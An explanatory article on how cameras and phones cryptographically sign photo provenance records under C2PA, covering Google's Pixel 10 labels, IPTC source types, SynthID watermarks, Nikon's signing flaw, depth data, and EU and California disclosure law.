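
1. The camera takes the picture and finishes processing it.
2. Its software writes a list of statements, called assertions, such as the time, the device and how the file began.
3. It calculates a fingerprint of the picture and adds that to the list.
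4. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device.
5. It stores the signed list in the file with a certificate, in which an authority vouches for the matching public key.
6. A viewer's software calculates the fingerprint again, checks the signature with the public key and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

An example with small numbers shows why nobody can forge one common kind of signature without the private key. Suppose the fingerprint is 5, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The camera calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The viewer's software calculates 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the fingerprint. If somebody edits the picture and its fingerprint becomes 6, the signature still gives 5, so the check fails.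 A forger could work out this private key from the public key, but real keys use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the key stayed in the camera and the camera's software worked properly, that camera produced the file. The signature doesn't prove that the scene looked like the picture, and C2PA warns that provenance information alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

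A signature also can't show that the list of processing steps is complete, because the camera's own software wrote the list. The signed record protects against changes by anyone who handles the picture later, but a viewer still has to trust the camera's maker. If a learned model in the camera turned a blurred 3 on a number plate into a crisp 8, the camera would sign the picture showing the 8, and that picture would pass every check.

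### What the Pixel 10 signs

Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a record to every JPEG that their camera app takes, whether or not it uses AI. According to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), a security chip generates and stores the keys used to sign these records. Before Google issues a certificate, the phone has to prove that it is genuine, that it started up securely and that the request comes from the real camera app. A protected clock, which the owner can't reset, adds a signed time even when the phone is offline.

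Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can use the keys to link a photographer's anonymous pictures to those she publishes under her own name. This protects people who photograph the police, for example. But an investigator who might want to show that two pictures came from the same phone can't use the keys to do so.

The camera app earned the highest security rating C2PA had defined at the time, but Lynch and Hanna caution that the system depends on an intact app and operating system with current security updates. The chip keeps the signing key secret but can't check whether the picture it receives from the app is genuine.

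Google Photos summarises the record under the heading "How this was made". According to Google, an ordinary Pixel 10 picture shows "Media captured with a camera". Generative edits that create new pixels, such as removing a passer-by, add "Edited with AI tools", while a crop adds "Edited with non-AI tools". If another company's app did not record whether an edit used AI, Google Photos shows a warning that the edit may have used it. Android Authority reported that Pro Res Zoom pictures also get a small magnifying glass icon with a sparkle in the photo grid.

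These categories leave out ordinary learned processing. Google says the Pixel's zoom uses machine learning even at magnifications too low for the diffusion model, but a picture taken at 20x would presumably be labelled only "Media captured with a camera". The same would apply to a night photo in which a learned model removed a faint light along with the noise.

Google's reason for signing every picture makes this omission more important. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on AI pictures assume that unlabelled ones are free of AI. Google therefore wants to separate pictures with proof of how they were made from those without it. But the same effect can occur within the record, because a viewer who knows that Google marks AI edits, and sees no such mark, will probably conclude that no AI affected the picture.

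### The standard labels

C2PA takes its labels for a picture's origin from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* defines about a dozen and a half current labels, including these:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital capture | A recording of a real scene by a camera or other device |
| Computational capture | Several frames of a real scene, merged automatically by signal processing, non-generative AI or both |
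| Composite of captured elements | A mix of several real captures |
| Algorithmically altered | Sharpening, noise removal and similar changes that leave the main content alone |
| Edited using generative AI | Correction, enhancement or additions by a generative model |
| Created using generative AI | A picture made by a model trained on captured content |
| Screen capture | A copy of what a computer or phone was displaying |

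Before the Pixel 10, Google Photos already used some of these labels. 9to5Google (2024) reported that the app marked pictures from Zoom Enhance, an earlier tool, as edited with generative AI, and group photographs from Best Take as composites of captured elements. But that information was unsigned, and Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* says that people can change or remove it.

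The computational capture label does not distinguish fixed processing from learned reconstruction. A phone that averages nine frames by a fixed rule and a phone that merges them with a neural network can both use it. The two pictures may be equally good, but a viewer needs to know which method was used to tell whether a detail could have come from training examples.

The standard can include this information. C2PA's paper describes an optional disclosure that names the model. A record can also mark the altered part of a picture with a rectangle or polygon, or the altered seconds of a recording. For Pro Res Zoom, the marked area could be the whole picture except any people the phone detected, since Google designed the enhancement not to change them.

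A record can even list the inputs to a generative model, including the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. If a phone recorded the seed, the exact model version and a fingerprint of the picture before enhancement, anyone with that earlier picture and the same model could rerun the step and check that the result matched. They could also change the seed to see which details changed. Camera makers rarely share their models with outsiders, so for now this would mostly help the makers and any auditors they give access to.

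### Watermarks

SynthID, Google's watermark, is a pattern of very slight changes to pixel values across a picture. People can't see the pattern, but a trained detector can recognise it. Copying the pixels usually copies the pattern too, so the watermark can survive compression, cropping or a screenshot that would remove a signed record. This is how AFP's fact-checkers could still find a SynthID watermark in the altered pictures from the war with Iran.

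The detector's result is statistical, so it can miss a watermark or, rarely, report one that isn't there. A signature check is exact, but changing one pixel makes it fail. A watermark also doesn't record the file's history. It shows that Google's AI produced or edited the picture but not which part it changed, and a picture without one may still come from another company's generator.

C2PA allows a watermark to point to an online copy of a picture's record, so that a viewer can recover the record if someone removes it from the file. The viewer's software has to support this, and Google Photos does not read records stored separately from the picture.

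### Where signing has failed

Nikon introduced C2PA signing on its Z6III camera in August 2025, mainly for news organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Eight days later it confirmed that the camera could sign pictures it had not taken, a fault the photographer Adam Horshack had found. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, so photographers who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof of where their pictures came from.

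Revoking a certificate helps only if the viewer's software checks for revoked certificates, and the available checking tools did not do so by default. The forged pictures had mathematically valid signatures because the camera had signed them, but they failed once Horshack turned the revocation check on. heise's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them.

A working camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. IPTC's screen capture label doesn't cover this case, because it is for screenshots, and a phone pointed at a monitor takes an ordinary photograph. In the Samsung moon test, the phone photographed a blurred moon on a monitor and produced a picture with craters. A phone that signs its photographs would have attached a valid record to that picture.

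The most common failure is probably that the record disappears. C2PA accepts that anyone can remove a record, and acknowledges in its guidance for developers that stripping attached data from files is a current industry practice. Google Messages can now display records, but according to Android Authority it shows nothing if the file has no compatible one. The recipient then can't tell a genuine picture that lost its record from a fake that never had one. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust pictures without records.

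### Depth data and signed raw readings

A camera can make pictures of screens easier to detect by recording depth. A phone with two lenses sees a nearby object from slightly different positions, so the object shifts between the two pictures by

shift = f × b / z

Here b is the distance between the lenses, z is the distance to the object and f is the focal length measured in pixels. With lenses 2 centimetres apart and a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a hill 6 kilometres away shifts by a hundredth of a pixel between the two images. A picture of that hill on a monitor 60 centimetres away shifts by 100 pixels. If the phone signs the measured shift along with the picture, a checker can tell that the phone photographed something within arm's reach and not a distant hill.

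A forger could project the picture onto a wall 60 metres away, where the shift falls to one pixel. Genuine photographs can also have flat subjects, such as posters. The depth also has to be measured, because many phones estimate it with a learned model, which might give a hill on a monitor the same depth as a real hill.

Depth data can't reveal a false detail that the phone's own processing added to a real scene. Signing the raw readings, as Apple does in the iPhone 18 Pro's Reference mode, is a better remedy for that. If the finished picture's record also contains a fingerprint of the raw frames, a checker can confirm that those frames belong to the picture and reprocess them with a fixed method. Somebody has to keep the frames, because a C2PA record does not usually contain the earlier files it refers to. The camera should also sign the frames before any learned model changes them, which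 may be impossible if the sensor runs such a model on its own chip.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The law firm Paul Weiss says it requires companies that provide AI systems which generate synthetic images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty applies to narrow tools as well as general ones, so a zoom model is not exempt just because it does only one job. Under the EU's amending law of July 2026, generators on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

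The duty does not cover systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July, are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood, in its *EU AI Act Update*, expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* gives correcting spelling and grammar as one example of standard editing, which offers little guidance on cameras.

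California's law AB 853, from October 2025, directly regulates makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders. For devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, makers must let users include a hidden disclosure and must embed it by default, as far as this is technically feasible. The disclosure gives the maker, the device and the time, but does not have to list the processing. A disclosure that met the law could therefore identify the phone that produced a false 8 without mentioning the model that generated it. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must also let users see standard provenance data and may not knowingly strip it, again where feasible. This should help with missing records sooner than the duties on device makers will.

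### Editing or generating

The usual tests for telling editing from generation don't work very well for cameras. Google's test is whether generative AI created new pixels, but ordinary demosaicing already estimates two of every three colour values. The type of model is also a poor guide, because a simple noise remover can erase a real light and a diffusion model can reproduce a real stain correctly.

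IPTC's test for an algorithmic alteration is whether the main content stayed the same. In the sharpened still of Alex Pretti, most of the scene stayed roughly the same, but the phone in his hand ended up looking like a gun. The EU's wording, "substantially alter", has a similar weakness. A picture at 100x zoom may match the blurry crop it came from almost exactly when shrunk back to that size. By that comparison the model altered very little, even though it may have invented every letter on a sign.

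A better test for evidence is whether the sensor readings determined a detail or the model supplied it. The answer depends on distance and light as well as on the software. The same noise remover might only edit a picture taken at noon but generate parts of one taken at midnight.

A phone can't apply the test exactly, but its maker could use known signs to find the phone's limits, as an owner can, and have it label pictures taken beyond them. But a large share of night pictures might then carry an AI label, and people would stop noticing it. The European Commission (2026) calls this "banner blindness" in its guidelines, when discussing notices on chatbots.

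Camera makers therefore probably have to reserve visible warnings for the clearest cases, such as Pro Res Zoom. But the signed record could list every learned step, including noise removal, because few people open it unless they have a reason to doubt the picture. Makers could start doing this without waiting for agreement on where editing ends.
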